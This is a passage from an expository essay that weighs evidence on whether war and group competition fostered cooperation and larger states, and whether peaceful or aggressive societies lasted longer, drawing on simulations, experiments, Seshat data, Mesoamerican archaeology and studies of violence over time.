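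Let *b* be the benefit that cooperation brings to the group and *c* its cost to the individual. Let *r*<sub>0</sub> measure how alike two members of the same group are, compared with the population as a whole, and *r*<sub>1</sub> how alike members of neighbouring groups are. If there are many groups, selection is weak, and people are as likely to die when their group is replaced as when another member replaces them, cooperation spreads when

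- *b*/*c* > (1 − *r*<sub>0</sub>)/*r*<sub>0</sub>, if groups compete with all other groups
- *b*/*c* > (1 − *r*<sub>0</sub>)/(*r*<sub>0</sub> − *r*<sub>1</sub>), if they compete with their neighbours.

If *r*<sub>0</sub> is 0.5 and *r*<sub>1</sub> is 0.3, the benefit only has to exceed the cost when all groups compete with each other, but it has to be more than two and a half times the cost when competition is local. Local competition also tends to make members of a group more alike, which helps cooperators, but Akdeniz and van Veelen prove that this never fully offsets the disadvantage when there are more than three groups. Researchers who have used real populations to estimate how easily cooperation could evolve have usually assumed competition among all groups, so their estimates are probably too favourable.

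### Repeated dealing and group competition together

*Super-additive cooperation* (Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues, 2024) finds that repeated dealings with the same partners, the obvious alternative explanation for why people evolved to cooperate, don't reliably produce cooperation either.

In the simulations, two people take turns giving each other some of what they have, and every gift doubles in value for the recipient. At first, evolution favours people who start generously and give back slightly more than they receive. Soon everyone gives nearly all they can. Nobody then makes small gifts, so how people would respond to one hardly matters and drifts at random.

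That allows what Efferson and colleagues call ambiguous reciprocity. An ambiguous player might answer a gift of 2 with 4, but a gift of 9 with only 6. Such players spread, then lose out to players who always give back a little less than they received, and cooperation collapses. Letting partners meet 1,000 times instead of 100 makes almost no difference. The problem didn't appear in earlier models because they included only simpler strategies. The two towns in the previous section are safer because they can work out what they would lose from a raid, whereas an evolving population can't look ahead.

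Competition between groups also fails to produce cooperation on its own, for the reasons sceptics give: groups quickly become alike, and cooperative groups often face each other. But when people deal repeatedly with members of their own group and the groups also compete, cooperation evolves under many conditions where neither would be enough alone. Competition between groups holds back the ambiguous players before they can ruin cooperation everywhere.

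So group selection can help produce cooperation without being its only cause. But in the simulations, people usually evolve to reward generosity within their group and to give back less than they receive from outsiders. Efferson and colleagues found the same pattern when people in Papua New Guinea played a single round of the game with members of their own group and of another.

### A laboratory in Valencia and riots in Belfast

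In *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game* (2016), Eckel, Fatas and colleagues put 168 students at the University of Valencia into groups of four. In each round, every student received 50 units of money and could keep them or put some into a common pot. Each unit in the pot paid half a unit to each of the four members, so the group received two units in total, but the contributor lost half a unit. Some students learned at the start that the lowest-earning third of the groups would have to stop playing after ten rounds and receive only their basic allowance from then on.

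Groups under this threat put 92% of their money into the pot, compared with 35% in ordinary groups. Fear of elimination wasn't enough to explain the difference, since students who faced elimination as individuals contributed only 36%. Rivalry wasn't enough either, since groups that merely expected to hear how they ranked contributed 42%. After the weaker groups dropped out and the threat was gone, the survivors' contributions fell from 85% to 28% over the next ten rounds. The students had responded to the rules, and nothing suggests the experience made them more cooperative people.

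In Valencia, competition raised cooperation within groups even though no group could attack another or take its money. In a smaller pilot experiment by Rebers and Koopmans, 70% of participants contributed when groups competed for a cash bonus, compared with 36% to 38% when there was no rival group.

Real conflict may work differently. In December 2012 Belfast's city council voted to fly the British flag over City Hall on only 18 days a year, and months of rioting between Protestants and Catholics followed. *Inter-Group Conflict and Cooperation*, by the anthropologists Silva and Mace (2015), reports 228 observations of generosity in two of the city's neighbourhoods, collected before, during and after the riots. After answering a questionnaire, each resident received five £1 coins and could put any of them into a collection box for a children's charity, a local Catholic primary school or a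 local Protestant one.

If conflict promotes parochial altruism, people should have given more to their own side's school during the riots and less to the other side's. But donations fell by about £1 overall, and those to people's own side fell by £1.23, though the data are also compatible with a drop of more than £2.50 or a very small rise. After the riots, donations to people's own side rose by about £1.04.

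Several earlier studies had found that people who had lived through violence were more generous in economic games. Silva and Mace suspect that such games are a poor guide to everyday behaviour, and point out that few of the studies checked who received the generosity. Competition may increase cooperation mainly where cooperation helps a group to win, which is perhaps the simplest way to reconcile the Valencia and Belfast results. In Valencia, contributing to the pot saved a group from elimination, whereas in Belfast, giving a few pounds to a primary school did not help a group in a riot.

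### A test on ten thousand years of history

Turchin has long argued that war between societies made them larger and better organised. *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) tests this against the main rival theories, using data on 373 societies that occupied 35 regions of the world between 9600 BCE and 1900 CE. The data come from Seshat, a databank in which researchers record facts about past societies in a standard form.

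They measured complexity in three ways. The first, scale, combined a society's population, its territory and the size of its largest settlement. The second counted the levels in its administrative, military and settlement hierarchies. The third recorded how specialised its government was. They then tried to predict each measure from 17 variables representing different theories. The variables covered farming, trade, money, irrigation, roads, class divisions, religion and war.

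Turchin and colleagues tested whether a society's weapons in one century helped to predict its size in the next, after accounting for its size and farming in the first. They compared different centuries because a correlation between weapons and large states would not show which caused the other. They tested more than 100,000 combinations of variables, using a score that rewards accurate predictions and penalises each extra variable.

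The best combinations of predictors included both farming and military technology. More productive farming and a longer history of farming both helped, but the strongest predictor by far was the arrival of iron and cavalry, which spread across Eurasia in the first millennium BCE. Trade, money, irrigation and public works added little. The best models based on farming and these peaceful functions scored 23 to 63 points worse than the best models based on farming and war, and a gap of 10 points usually counts as decisive.

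For scale, the fitted equation is

next century's scale = −0.24 + 1.2 × scale − 0.04 × scale² + 0.10 × farm productivity + 0.00002 × years of farming + 0.16 × iron and cavalry

One extra point of scale means about ten times as many people or ten times as much land. The last variable goes from 0 to 2 when iron and cavalry have both arrived, which adds 0.32 to the next century's scale, roughly doubling the number of people or the amount of land. This increase leads to further growth in later centuries. Five thousand years of farming add only 0.1. The squared term gradually stops the growth, so the model predicts a surge followed by a plateau.

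The history of the largest empires looks much like this. In each main region of Eurasia, empires of around 3 million square kilometres appeared three or four centuries after cavalry arrived. The largest ones then stayed at about that size for nearly two thousand years, until gunpowder came into use. Turchin and colleagues also point to Hawaii, where several chiefdoms had coexisted for generations. Soon after Western guns became available, one chief, Kamehameha, used them to bring all the islands under his rule.

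Farming was evidently not enough to produce large states. Of the world's regions where farming was common by 500 BCE, 23% had not produced a state of 100,000 square kilometres by 1500 CE.

### Do better weapons mean more war?

Nobody knows how many people died in most ancient wars, so Turchin and colleagues (2022) used military technology as a stand-in for conflict. *Rise of the war machines* (Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues, 2021) built the measure from 46 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a society used a given kind of armour, bow, metal or fortification. Armour and walls are expensive, and people are more willing to pay for them when their neighbours are dangerous. The 2022 paper also reports that the measure closely tracks a separate estimate of how intense warfare was.

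In the 2021 analysis, a state's size and government were weak predictors of its later military technology. World population, closeness to the main trade routes across Eurasia, and the spread of iron and horses were much better predictors. This is evidence against the reverse explanation, that large states developed better weapons because they were large. Cavalry, for example, came from stateless peoples of the steppe north of the Black Sea.

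Horses and iron also have uses outside war. Messengers and merchants ride horses, and faster news might have let rulers govern more land. Farmers used iron axes to clear forests and iron ploughs to work heavier soil. The more general index of weapons and armour, which should be the better measure of conflict, did predict hierarchy and government, but its effect on the size of societies was too weak to distinguish from chance. The test's result for size therefore depends heavily on horses and iron.

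The archaeological record may also be biased towards the military explanation. Walls and swords last, whereas a weekly market in a field can vanish without trace. Statistical comparisons tend to favour the cause that researchers can measure more accurately, even when the other mattered just as much.

### The archaeologists' criticisms

The archaeologist Gary Feinman and the anthropologist Nikolay Kradin, who both co-authored the 2022 test, have since published critical essays on *The Great Holocene Transformation* (2025), the book in which Turchin develops the argument further. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* (Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos, 2026) lists them among those who question whether patterns across many societies can support Turchin's conclusions about causes. The review also reports a warning from the Egyptologist John Baines that comparing societies in this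 way can remove the local context needed to understand them.

Missing evidence in the databank has caused problems before. In 2019 several of its builders reported in *Nature* that complex societies came before belief in gods who punish wrongdoing. Other researchers then found that most of the relevant entries were blank, and that the team had treated "no evidence" as "no such belief". The result reversed when only observed data were used, and the team retracted the paper in 2021. The 2022 test fills gaps by a more standard method, estimating each missing value several times. Evidence of weapons is also easier to dig up than evidence of beliefs. The episode is still a good reason to want other researchers to repeat the 2022 test, though it doesn't refute it.

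The theory has had little independent checking. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos found 127 works in this field of mathematical history, and Turchin was an author of about a third of them. In *Toward a New Universal History?* (2026), the historian Walter Scheidel, who is sympathetic to the project, shows that other historians almost never cite it. He regrets this partly because they could help with cases that the theory explains badly, such as the Incas, who built an enormous empire without iron or cavalry. Turchin and colleagues observe that the Incas had llamas to carry supplies, but Scheidel thinks llamas do little to explain the empire's size.

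### When war holds societies together and when it breaks them

Ian Morris, an archaeologist and historian, extends the argument in *War! What Is It Good For?* (2014). He thinks war created larger societies, which became safer to live in. A conqueror wants subjects who pay taxes, and people can't pay much if they keep destroying each other's property. So rulers disarmed local lords, suppressed feuds and punished private violence, often brutally and mostly for their own benefit. Morris argues that over thousands of years this made people less likely to die violently, although the death rates behind that claim are disputed. He considers war a dreadful way to build peaceful societies, but finds hardly any cases where people built them by other means.

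Morris doesn't think every war has this effect. He calls wars productive if they create larger and safer societies and counterproductive if they break such societies up. In his account, the wars waged by mounted raiders from the steppe were counterproductive for much of the first fourteen centuries CE, and the great empires of Eurasia repeatedly fell apart. This fits the long plateau in Turchin's data. It also means that cavalry helped to destroy very large empires after helping to create them. Morris can mostly tell whether a war was productive only from its outcome, so his distinction describes the record better than it explains it.

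The economist Oded Galor (2026) argues in *Cultural Adaptation and the Uneven Emergence of Large-Scale Cooperation* that whether war holds a society together depends on how cooperative its people already were. Farming rewarded patience and self-restraint where crops gave high returns to those who planted and waited. Families that guarded against heavy losses were more likely to survive where bad weather struck whole regions at once. Early farming also made it worthwhile to invest in children's skills. Galor thinks these habits made people more reliable partners beyond their own kin. When war came, societies with these habits built armies, tax systems and granaries, while societies without them split into factions.

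He also argues that Turchin's evidence can't show that war made people cooperate. Seshat records the size of states and the ranks of their officials, which don't directly measure cooperation. A king may control a huge territory because a small ruling group cooperates well in robbing everyone else. The record is also fuller for societies that lasted, so it contains too few of those that war destroyed. And people who already cooperate well find it easier to raise an army, so they are more likely to go to war. Comparing war in one century with cooperation in the next doesn't solve this, because people who cooperate well in one century probably also did in the century before.

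Galor says that only something close to a natural experiment could settle whether war made societies more cooperative. War would have to reach some societies and not others, regardless of how cooperative they already were. The spread of cavalry is the closest case in the data. Farmers in China did not cause steppe peoples to learn to ride, and those closest to the steppe faced mounted raiders whether or not they trusted their neighbours. But societies near the steppe also tended to be near the great trade routes, so trade could explain some of the effect.

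His own theory has been tested less than the one he criticises. The essay offers no new data, and nobody has yet mapped how cooperative different peoples were before they went to war. Until somebody does, it is too easy to say that a society that collapsed under attack must have lacked the right habits. Still, he is right that outside threats have united some peoples and ruined others, and a theory that war simply produces cooperation can't explain that difference.

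The evidence that war helped make states larger seems fairly good. Military technology predicts their growth better than the peaceful alternatives Turchin and colleagues tried, and the timing fits in several parts of the world. The evidence that war made people more willing to make sacrifices for each other is much weaker. In Valencia the effect disappeared within ten rounds, in Belfast it never showed up, and Seshat doesn't measure this willingness.

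### Cooperative and aggressive at the same time

If war did much to build large societies, a group can be both cooperative and aggressive. Like Rome, the Aztec Empire would count as both, since it began as an alliance of three cities that pooled their forces and went on to exact tribute from much of central Mexico.

The survival claim assumes such a contest exists. Suppose a historian finds that well-organised states with loyal citizens lasted longer than badly organised ones. Those longer-lasting states might also have attacked their neighbours more often. To find out whether aggression shortens a society's life, the historian would have to compare societies that cooperated about equally at home but treated outsiders differently.

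Competition between groups could still favour cooperation without war, if cooperative groups grow faster or other groups imitate them. The Hutterites have prospered without fighting anyone, though they live under governments that keep the peace. Before such governments existed, a peaceful and prosperous group also risked being attacked by neighbours for its wealth.

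## Did cooperative societies last longer than aggressive ones?

Archaeologists can often work out how people governed a vanished city, but rarely how it treated its neighbours. So the most direct evidence on how long societies last mainly concerns cooperation within them.

In *Sustainability and duration of early central places in prehispanic Mesoamerica*, Feinman, Carballo and colleagues (2023) compared 24 towns and cities in the western half of Mesoamerica, a region that covers southern Mexico and its neighbours in Central America. All 24 became the main centre of their area between 1000 and 300 BCE. The archaeologists measured how long each remained the largest settlement in its area and had at least 1,000 people. They stopped counting if most of the people left, the centre lost its independence, or its government changed drastically. Monte Albán, on a hilltop in the Valley of Oaxaca,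 lasted 1,300 years and Cantona 1,050. The other 22 lasted between 200 and 850 years, and the average for all 24 was just over 600.

Each centre also has a score from 0 to 3 for how collective its government was, with up to one point for each of three features. The first is how its rulers funded themselves. A centre gets the full point if they relied on food and labour from their own people, and nothing if they relied on private estates, control of the luxury trade or plunder. The reasoning is that rulers who need ordinary people's taxes have to keep those people reasonably content. The second is whether councils and office-holders not named in inscriptions shared power, or kings with grand tombs and monuments to their ancestors held it. The third is architecture, where open plazas score well and closed-off palaces score badly.

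Centres with higher scores for collective governance tended to last longer, but some of them were short-lived. The two lowest scorers, La Venta and Tres Zapotes on the Gulf Coast, are famous for colossal stone heads that probably portray rulers. These two centres lasted for a somewhat shorter time than centres elsewhere. Feinman and his colleagues mention a similar tendency in a worldwide sample of premodern states, but it was not statistically significant.

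*Collaborative and Competitive Strategies in the Variability and Resiliency of Large-Scale Societies* (Feinman and Carballo, 2018) covers a wider range of places and periods than the 2023 comparison and gives durations for 22 Mesoamerican centres. Centres scoring 2 or more for collective government lasted 525 years on average, and those scoring 1 or less lasted 311. The correlation was 0.59, so differences in the score account for about a third of the variation in how long the centres lasted. Early centres tended to be more collective than later ones, so some of the difference in duration may be due to the period rather than the government. The 2023 comparison largely avoids that problem by including only early centres.

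One score can also hide changes in how a society was governed. After a rival city captured and killed the thirteenth king of Copán, a Maya city, his successor shared power with the nobility through a council house. The next king went back to glorifying the dynasty. Carballo and Feinman (2024), in *Collective Action and the Reframing of Early Mesoamerica*, stress that a single society can swing between the two styles of rule. Monte Albán moved towards personal rule near the end, as it lost control of the region. The change in government may have weakened the city, or the city's decline may have made it easier for one family to take over.

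The Field Museum announced in a 2023 press release, *Archaeological study of 24 ancient Mexican cities*, that collective government, infrastructure and collaboration "all help societies last longer". In the paper itself, however, Feinman and his colleagues declined to extend their findings even to the rest of Mesoamerica.

### A cooperative city could still be a conqueror

The score barely measures how a city treated outsiders. A city might lose up to a point for living on plunder, but one that conquered its neighbours and taxed its own people could still score 3.

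Monte Albán, the longest-lasting city in the comparison, may have combined cooperation at home with aggression abroad. Its builders put up hundreds of carvings of naked, contorted men, which many archaeologists interpret as slain captives. Slabs on another building seem to name conquered places. In a canyon to the north, excavators found the remains of a rack of human skulls, apparently from the period when Monte Albán took over the area. Some archaeologists dispute these interpretations.

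Distance from rivals also seems to have mattered. Centres that grew up without a competitor nearby lasted over two centuries longer on average, and every centre that lasted more than 700 years was one of these.

| Centre | Years as the main centre | Layout | Nearest comparable centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Monte Albán** | 1,300 | One main plaza | At least 100 km away, over mountains |
| **Cantona** | 1,050 | Several separate complexes | None close by |
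| **Cuicuilco** | 700 | One main plaza | None close by at first |
| **Monte Negro** | 200 | Several separate complexes | 25 to 30 km away |

Monte Negro is the most instructive of these because, like Monte Albán, it was a compact hilltop town where people lived on terraces. Neighbours on a terrace usually shared its front wall and drains, so they had to cooperate to keep their homes standing. But Monte Negro had rivals within two days' walk and few nearby villages to supply food in a bad year.

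Feinman and his colleagues then combined three measures: how densely people lived, how much building work households shared, and whether the centre had a single central plaza. Centres with high combined scores lasted several centuries longer than those with low ones. Only four centres had both a top score and no close rival: Monte Albán, Cantona, Xochitecatl and Cuicuilco. Cuicuilco declined after volcanic eruptions and the rise of the great city of Teotihuacan nearby. The pattern is interesting, but with only four cities and several possible explanations to test, it could easily be luck.

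### Communes with nobody to fight

The communes of nineteenth-century America offer a simpler test of cooperation within a group, since they faced no threat of conquest by one another. In a study of 200 of them published in 2000, the anthropologist Richard Sosis found that 39% of the religious communes still existed twenty years after their founding, compared with 6% of the secular ones.

Sosis and Eric Bressler followed this up in 2003 by studying 83 communes more closely. Religious communes lasted longer if they demanded more of their members, such as giving up alcohol, certain foods or contact with the outside world. Sosis and Bressler think such demands keep out people who want the benefits of communal life without doing their share. But secular communes with stricter rules did not last any longer. People who choose a demanding religious life may also be more committed to begin with.

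The Shakers, who are pacifist and celibate, show that a society can last without continuing to spread. They have survived in America since the 1770s, but their membership has fallen from a peak of several thousand to a handful.

Communes are good evidence that groups last longer when their members cooperate. But they provide almost no evidence about whether aggression helps a group last, because American courts and soldiers kept the peace around them.

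### How often groups died out in New Guinea

Much of New Guinea had no such authority until colonial officials arrived in the twentieth century. In a 1995 paper, Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson searched ethnographers' reports from five parts of the island for groups that had disappeared, mostly through war. Depending on the place and the assumptions, between about 2% and 31% of groups disappeared in each 25-year generation. The victors seldom killed everybody, and most of the losers fled and joined relatives or allies elsewhere.

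Soltis and his colleagues concluded that a custom that helps groups survive would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way. A simple calculation gives about the same answer. Suppose 10% of the groups without the custom die out each generation, groups with it never do, and the survivors fill the empty land in proportion to their numbers. The ratio of groups with the custom to groups without it then grows by a ninth each generation. For the custom to spread from 10% of groups to 90%, the ratio must grow 81-fold, which takes about 42 generations, or just over 1,000 years. If 20% of the groups without it die out each generation, the spread takes about 500 years.

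The true figure is probably higher, because many groups die out through bad luck. A custom also has to remain useful for all that time, which is hard when a new weapon or crop can change what is useful within a generation. Groups can copy a successful neighbour much faster than wars can eliminate unsuccessful ones.

The New Guinea figures show how often groups disappeared, but not whether the losers were less cooperative among themselves or less aggressive than the winners.

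### Did peaceful states outlive aggressive ones?

Harrison published his case for peaceful aliens in *Acta Astronautica* in 2000 as *The relative stability of belligerent and peaceful societies*. The case needs evidence about how societies treat each other. In *Networking with Our Galactic Neighbors*, an essay written at about the same time, he calls its conclusion "my guess".

Most of his evidence is that wars have become rarer and democracies more common. But peaceful states could become more common without lasting longer than other states.

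Harrison's claim that unaggressive states with defensive allies last longer comes from a computer simulation by Thomas Cusack and Richard Stoll, published in 1994. He likes this kind of evidence because it is unaffected by the accidents of world history. But the results depend on what the programmers assumed, such as how reliably allies turn up and how much stronger a state becomes by conquering another. The successful states were also not pacifist, since joining a defensive alliance means promising to fight.

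Stoll (1997), in *Nice states finish... pretty well*, studied real disputes between 1816 and 1992 in which states intervened in line with the principles of collective security, under which countries act together against an aggressor. These interventions were likely to bring higher casualties than other actions in a dispute. The title suggests that he thought well of them overall, but whether an intervention succeeds is a separate question from whether a state survives.

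The same goes for deterrence, which an older survey, *Military deterrence in history* (Naroll, Bullough and Naroll, 1974), examines. An army that deters attack should help a state survive, but a state can also last for centuries under constant attack, as the Byzantine Empire did.

Harrison's best historical argument is that would-be world conquerors have run into internal weaknesses and alliances of frightened neighbours, and none has subdued the whole planet. When Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, a coalition drove it out within seven months. The Assyrians terrorised much of the Middle East until the Babylonians and Medes joined forces and sacked their capital in 612 BCE.

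But coalitions can fail. In ancient China, the state of Qin faced six major rivals who allied against it several times. Qin bribed some of their ministers, broke up the alliances and conquered the rivals one by one, finishing in 221 BCE.

### How long did empires last?

Some conquering societies lasted a long time. Rome spent centuries subduing its neighbours, and the eastern half of its empire survived until the Ottomans conquered it in 1453. The Ottoman Empire lasted about six hundred years.

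Someone who believes that cooperative societies last longer could answer that both empires lasted because they learned to govern the people they had conquered. Rome gradually gave them citizenship and eventually took emperors from the provinces. This probably explains much of why the empires lasted. If so, cooperation within the empires helped them keep territory they had taken by force, but it did not protect their neighbours.

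In 2023, the ecologist Marten Scheffer and his colleagues studied the lifespans of hundreds of premodern states, using statistical methods also used to study animal deaths and machine breakdowns. A state's risk of ending rose steeply during its first two centuries or so and then levelled off. They suggest that growing inequality and environmental damage were among the causes. Their analysis of age does not compare peaceful states with aggressive ones.

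One of those colleagues, Luke Kemp, goes further in *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a history of how societies collapse. He argues that states built on domination become fragile as their elites take more and more for themselves. By his count, states lasted 326 years on average, but empires of more than a million square kilometres averaged only 155.

Kemp's figures fit the idea that aggression makes states collapse sooner, since almost all large empires grew by conquest. Size could explain the figures equally well, because distant provinces are hard to govern and easy to lose. Comparing averages can also mislead, because an empire that lasts 155 years may have destroyed a dozen states as it grew, some of them quite young. Aggressive states can therefore collapse early and still last longer than most of the states they attack.

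### The Moriori

The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, gave up killing people. According to their tradition, an ancestor called Nunuku forbade it, and men settled quarrels with duels that ended when somebody drew blood. The ban seems to have held for centuries.

In late 1835 about 900 Māori from two tribes arrived with guns on a European ship. They had lost land in the wars that followed the arrival of muskets in New Zealand. About 1,700 Moriori lived on the islands, and some of the younger men wanted to fight. A council of elders decided that Nunuku's law still applied and that they should offer the newcomers peace and a share of the islands' resources. The invaders killed around 300 people and enslaved the rest. By 1862, after years of slavery and disease, only about 100 Moriori were left.

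The Moriori may well have lasted so long because they did not kill each other. A few thousand people on remote islands with limited food could have destroyed themselves in a feud. But their refusal to fight outsiders was safe only until ships brought outsiders to the islands.

This is strong evidence against any version of the survival claim in which being peaceful is enough for a society to last. It does not refute Harrison's argument, which favours states that defend themselves and each other.

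### Peaceful, or just left alone?

The Moriori case suggests that some peaceful societies lasted because nobody could attack them. Anthropologists have found a similar pattern on a larger scale.

*Toward the Evolution of a More Civil World* (Ember and Ember, 2004) drew on descriptions of 186 societies, most of them pre-industrial. An outside power, usually a Western colonial one, had forced some of them to stop fighting. Among the others, fewer than one in ten had little or no war, and more than 70% fought at least once a year. So a society that appears peaceful in the anthropological record may have been pacified by a colonial power.

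Societies also seem to develop peaceful habits after they gain outside protection. Ember and Ember found that societies trained their boys to be less aggressive once an outside power had stopped them fighting. Societies pacified more than ten years before anyone described them emphasised aggression less than those pacified later. If peaceful habits had come first and made these societies easy to pacify, the date should have made little difference.

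In *Warlike and Peaceful Societies*, Fog (2017) proposes that people evolved to adapt to either war or peace, and become more authoritarian and belligerent when their group is in danger. On this view, safety makes a society peaceful, so crediting its long life to its peacefulness confuses cause and effect.

Some other condition could also make a society both peaceful and long-lived. *Climate stability and low population pressure predict peaceful interactions over 10,000 years*, a study of the Central Andes, finds that a stable climate predicted peace better than average climate conditions did. Its explanation is that erratic weather can cause shortages for people who already have barely enough to live on. Reliable harvests should also help a society last, whether or not its people are peaceful.

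A state's survival also depends on its location, which it can do little to change however well it behaves. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, argues that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, are especially likely to disappear. One reason is the commitment problem. Neither rival can trust the other to leave the buffer state alone, so each has an incentive to seize it first.

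Costa Rica abolished its army after a civil war in 1948 and has survived without one. It had joined a mutual defence treaty with the United States and most of Latin America, and its neighbours have had good reason to expect trouble if they invaded. Its success is encouraging evidence of what cooperation between states can achieve, but it doesn't show that a country without allies could safely abolish its army.

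### The societies missing from the record

Suppose 100 peaceful societies and 100 aggressive ones start out together. Neighbours destroy 80 of the peaceful ones after 50 years, while the other 20, in remote valleys, last 1,000 years. All the aggressive societies last 300 years. The peaceful societies last 240 years on average, 60 fewer than the aggressive ones. But if archaeologists only find societies that lasted at least a century, they will miss the 80 that were destroyed and wrongly conclude that peaceful societies last longer.

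The surviving evidence could also be biased towards aggressive societies, since conquerors' walls and monuments outlast most traces of peaceful life. Nobody knows how many societies of either kind are missing from the record. In the Mesoamerican comparison, the shortest-lived of the 24 centres lasted two centuries. Towns that failed sooner may have existed but left too little to study.

Feinman and Carballo excluded many late cities from their 2018 comparison of durations because the Spanish conquest had cut their histories short. This is reasonable if the aim is to learn which governments coped best with drought and local wars. But conquest by a stronger outsider is one of the main things that might end a cooperative society, so leaving out the largest example understates that danger when the question is whether such societies last longer. Statisticians would normally include these cities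 by counting each one as having lasted at least until the Spanish arrived.

It is often unclear when a society has ended. The Qin dynasty collapsed about fifteen years after it unified China, but the Han dynasty took over much of its system of government and ruled for most of the next four centuries. Historians who judge Qin by how long its dynasty lasted will see an aggressor that overreached and failed, while those who judge it by the unified state it created may call it one of the most successful conquests in history. The Moriori lost their independence and most of their people, but some survived, and their descendants reached a settlement with the New Zealand government over the Moriori's treatment, which became law in 2021.

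Ember and Ember used coders who did not know which hypotheses they were testing, but Feinman and Carballo scored their cities themselves. As specialists, they already had a good idea of which cities had lasted, and this knowledge could have unintentionally influenced whether they gave a half-point in doubtful cases.

Finally, the cases are not fully independent. Neighbouring cities shared crops, droughts, gods and ideas about government, so ten of them may provide only about as much evidence as two or three independent cases. One city's success could also contribute to another's failure. Teotihuacan's rise helped to bring Cuicuilco down, so their outcomes are not entirely separate pieces of evidence.

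## Has violence fallen as technology advanced?

Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* makes the best-known argument that violence has fallen over the long run. It draws on many kinds of evidence. The three records that matter most here start at different dates and concern different kinds of cooperation, though people often remember the evidence as showing a single continuous decline from the Stone Age to the present.

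| Record | Evidence | How far back | What a fall could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Killing in societies with and without states** | Injured skeletons, anthropologists' reports | Over 13,000 years, with huge gaps | More people living under common rules that keep the peace |
| **Homicide within states** | Court and coroners' records | About 1200 in parts of Europe | More cooperation within groups |
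| **War between states** | Lists of wars, estimates of battle deaths | About 1800, and patchily for 2,000 years | Less aggression between groups |

Some killings fall between these records. Stalin's purges, for example, count neither as ordinary homicides nor as deaths in a war between states.

### Did states make people safer?

The archaeologist Lawrence Keeley argued in *War Before Civilization* (1996) that people without states fought often, and that their wars killed a larger share of them than modern wars do. In *War in Human Civilization* (2006), Azar Gat estimated that violence killed about 15% of adult hunter-gatherers and 25% of the men. Pinker found that wars in 27 societies without states killed an average of 524 people per 100,000 each year. His figure for the world in the twentieth century is about 60, even including genocides and man-made famines. In *The Evolution of War* (2012),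 Morris writes that violence often killed 10–20% of people in Stone Age societies but only 1–2% in the twentieth century.

Gat and Morris give the share of people who eventually die by violence, while Pinker's 524 is a conflict death rate, or annual deaths from organised violence divided by population. If 3% of people die each year and organised violence causes 15% of those deaths, the conflict death rate is 450 per 100,000. In a healthier society where only 1% die each year, the same share gives a rate of 150.

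The anthropologist Douglas Fry thinks the high averages come from looking at the wrong societies. Many of the societies Pinker used, like the Yanomamö of the Amazon, grew crops, whereas for most of prehistory people lived in small bands that moved around in search of food. In 2013 Fry and Patrik Söderberg examined 148 killings in 21 such bands. In more than half, the killer acted alone, and nearly two-thirds resulted from accidents, executions, family disputes or personal quarrels. One society, the Tiwi of northern Australia, accounted for 69 of the 148.

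Pinker's archaeological evidence has similar problems. Another anthropologist, Brian Ferguson, checked Pinker's list of 21 excavated sites and found that some appeared twice under different names and others had only one violent death. Archaeologists are also more likely to write about a cemetery full of arrowheads than one without any. And some of the "war deaths" among the Aché of Paraguay and the Hiwi of Venezuela were killings by settlers, which are poor evidence of how people lived before there were states.

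Gat's best reply is the evidence from Australia, which was a continent of hunter-gatherers with almost no contact with farmers or states when British settlers arrived in 1788. William Buckley, an escaped convict who lived among Aboriginal people for 32 years from 1803, described frequent deadly fights between groups, though a journalist wrote up his story years later.

Fry's evidence also does more to show that war was rare than that violence was rare, because violence includes killings between neighbours as well as deaths in raids. The !Kung of the Kalahari, whom one writer called "the harmless people", had a homicide rate of around 30 per 100,000 a year in the early and mid-twentieth century, several times that of the United States today.

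Skeletal evidence avoids the problem of contact with outsiders. In *New insights on interpersonal violence in the Late Pleistocene*, Crevecoeur, Dias-Meirinho and colleagues (2021) re-examined the remains of 61 people buried at Jebel Sahaba in the Nile valley towards the end of the last ice age, and found over 100 previously unrecorded injuries. *Conflict, violence, and warfare among early farmers in Northwestern Europe* reports that, among 2,363 people from six regions, an average of 11% had a skull injury and 3% had a fatal one. The true level of violence was probably higher, since an arrow through the stomach may leave no mark on bone, although accidents could have caused some of the smaller dents.

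But bones rarely show who did the killing. *Subsistence strategy mediates ecological drivers of human violence* compares skeletons from seven world regions and treats them as evidence of violence in general, because they can't separate fights within groups from fights between them. People on the coast of the Atacama Desert lived in small societies without central government for 10,000 years. *Violence in fishing, hunting, and gathering societies of the Atacama Desert coast* reports violence throughout that time, and the chemistry of the bones suggests that much of it was between locals. Deadly violence rose sharply in the later periods, so even societies that never formed a state could become much more dangerous.

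I think people in most societies without states ran a higher risk of violent death than people in stable modern countries do. The size of the difference is very uncertain, and the evidence that mobile foragers often fought wars is weaker than Pinker's averages suggest.

### How a death rate can fall while wars grow

Even if the figures are right, they may partly reflect the size of societies. A village can send every able-bodied man to a fight, but a large country can't, because somebody has to feed, arm and pay the army. Oka, Kissel and colleagues argued in *Population is the main driver of war group size and conflict casualties* (2017) that this explains the trend without any decline in people's willingness to fight.

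They give the example of a society of 300 people with 100 warriors and a state of 10 million with an army of 50,000. Suppose each fights a war, and the small society loses a tenth of its warriors while the state loses a fifth of its army.

| | Small society | Large state |
|---|---|---|
| **Population** | 300 | 10,000,000 |
| **Fighters** | 100 | 50,000 |
| **Share of people who fight** | 33% | 0.5% |
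| **Fighters killed** | 10 | 10,000 |
| **Deaths per 100,000 people** | 3,333 | 100 |

The state's war kills a thousand times as many people and is twice as dangerous for each soldier, but the share of its population killed is 33 times lower.

Across 295 societies, Oka and his colleagues found that the number of fighters scales roughly with population to the power 0.86, so a population ten times as large has about seven times as many fighters. Across 430 conflicts, deaths scale with the size of the force to the power 1.18, so a force ten times as large suffers about 15 times as many deaths.

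These two results almost cancel out. A population ten times as large would have seven times as many fighters and about ten times as many deaths, so the death rate would barely change. This is only a rough check, because the two results come from different data. Oka and colleagues estimate directly that, in the world wars, countries with ten times the population had about 6.6 times as many deaths, but a tenfold increase in deaths is within the margin of error. Scale therefore seems unlikely to explain a drop as large as the one Pinker reports.

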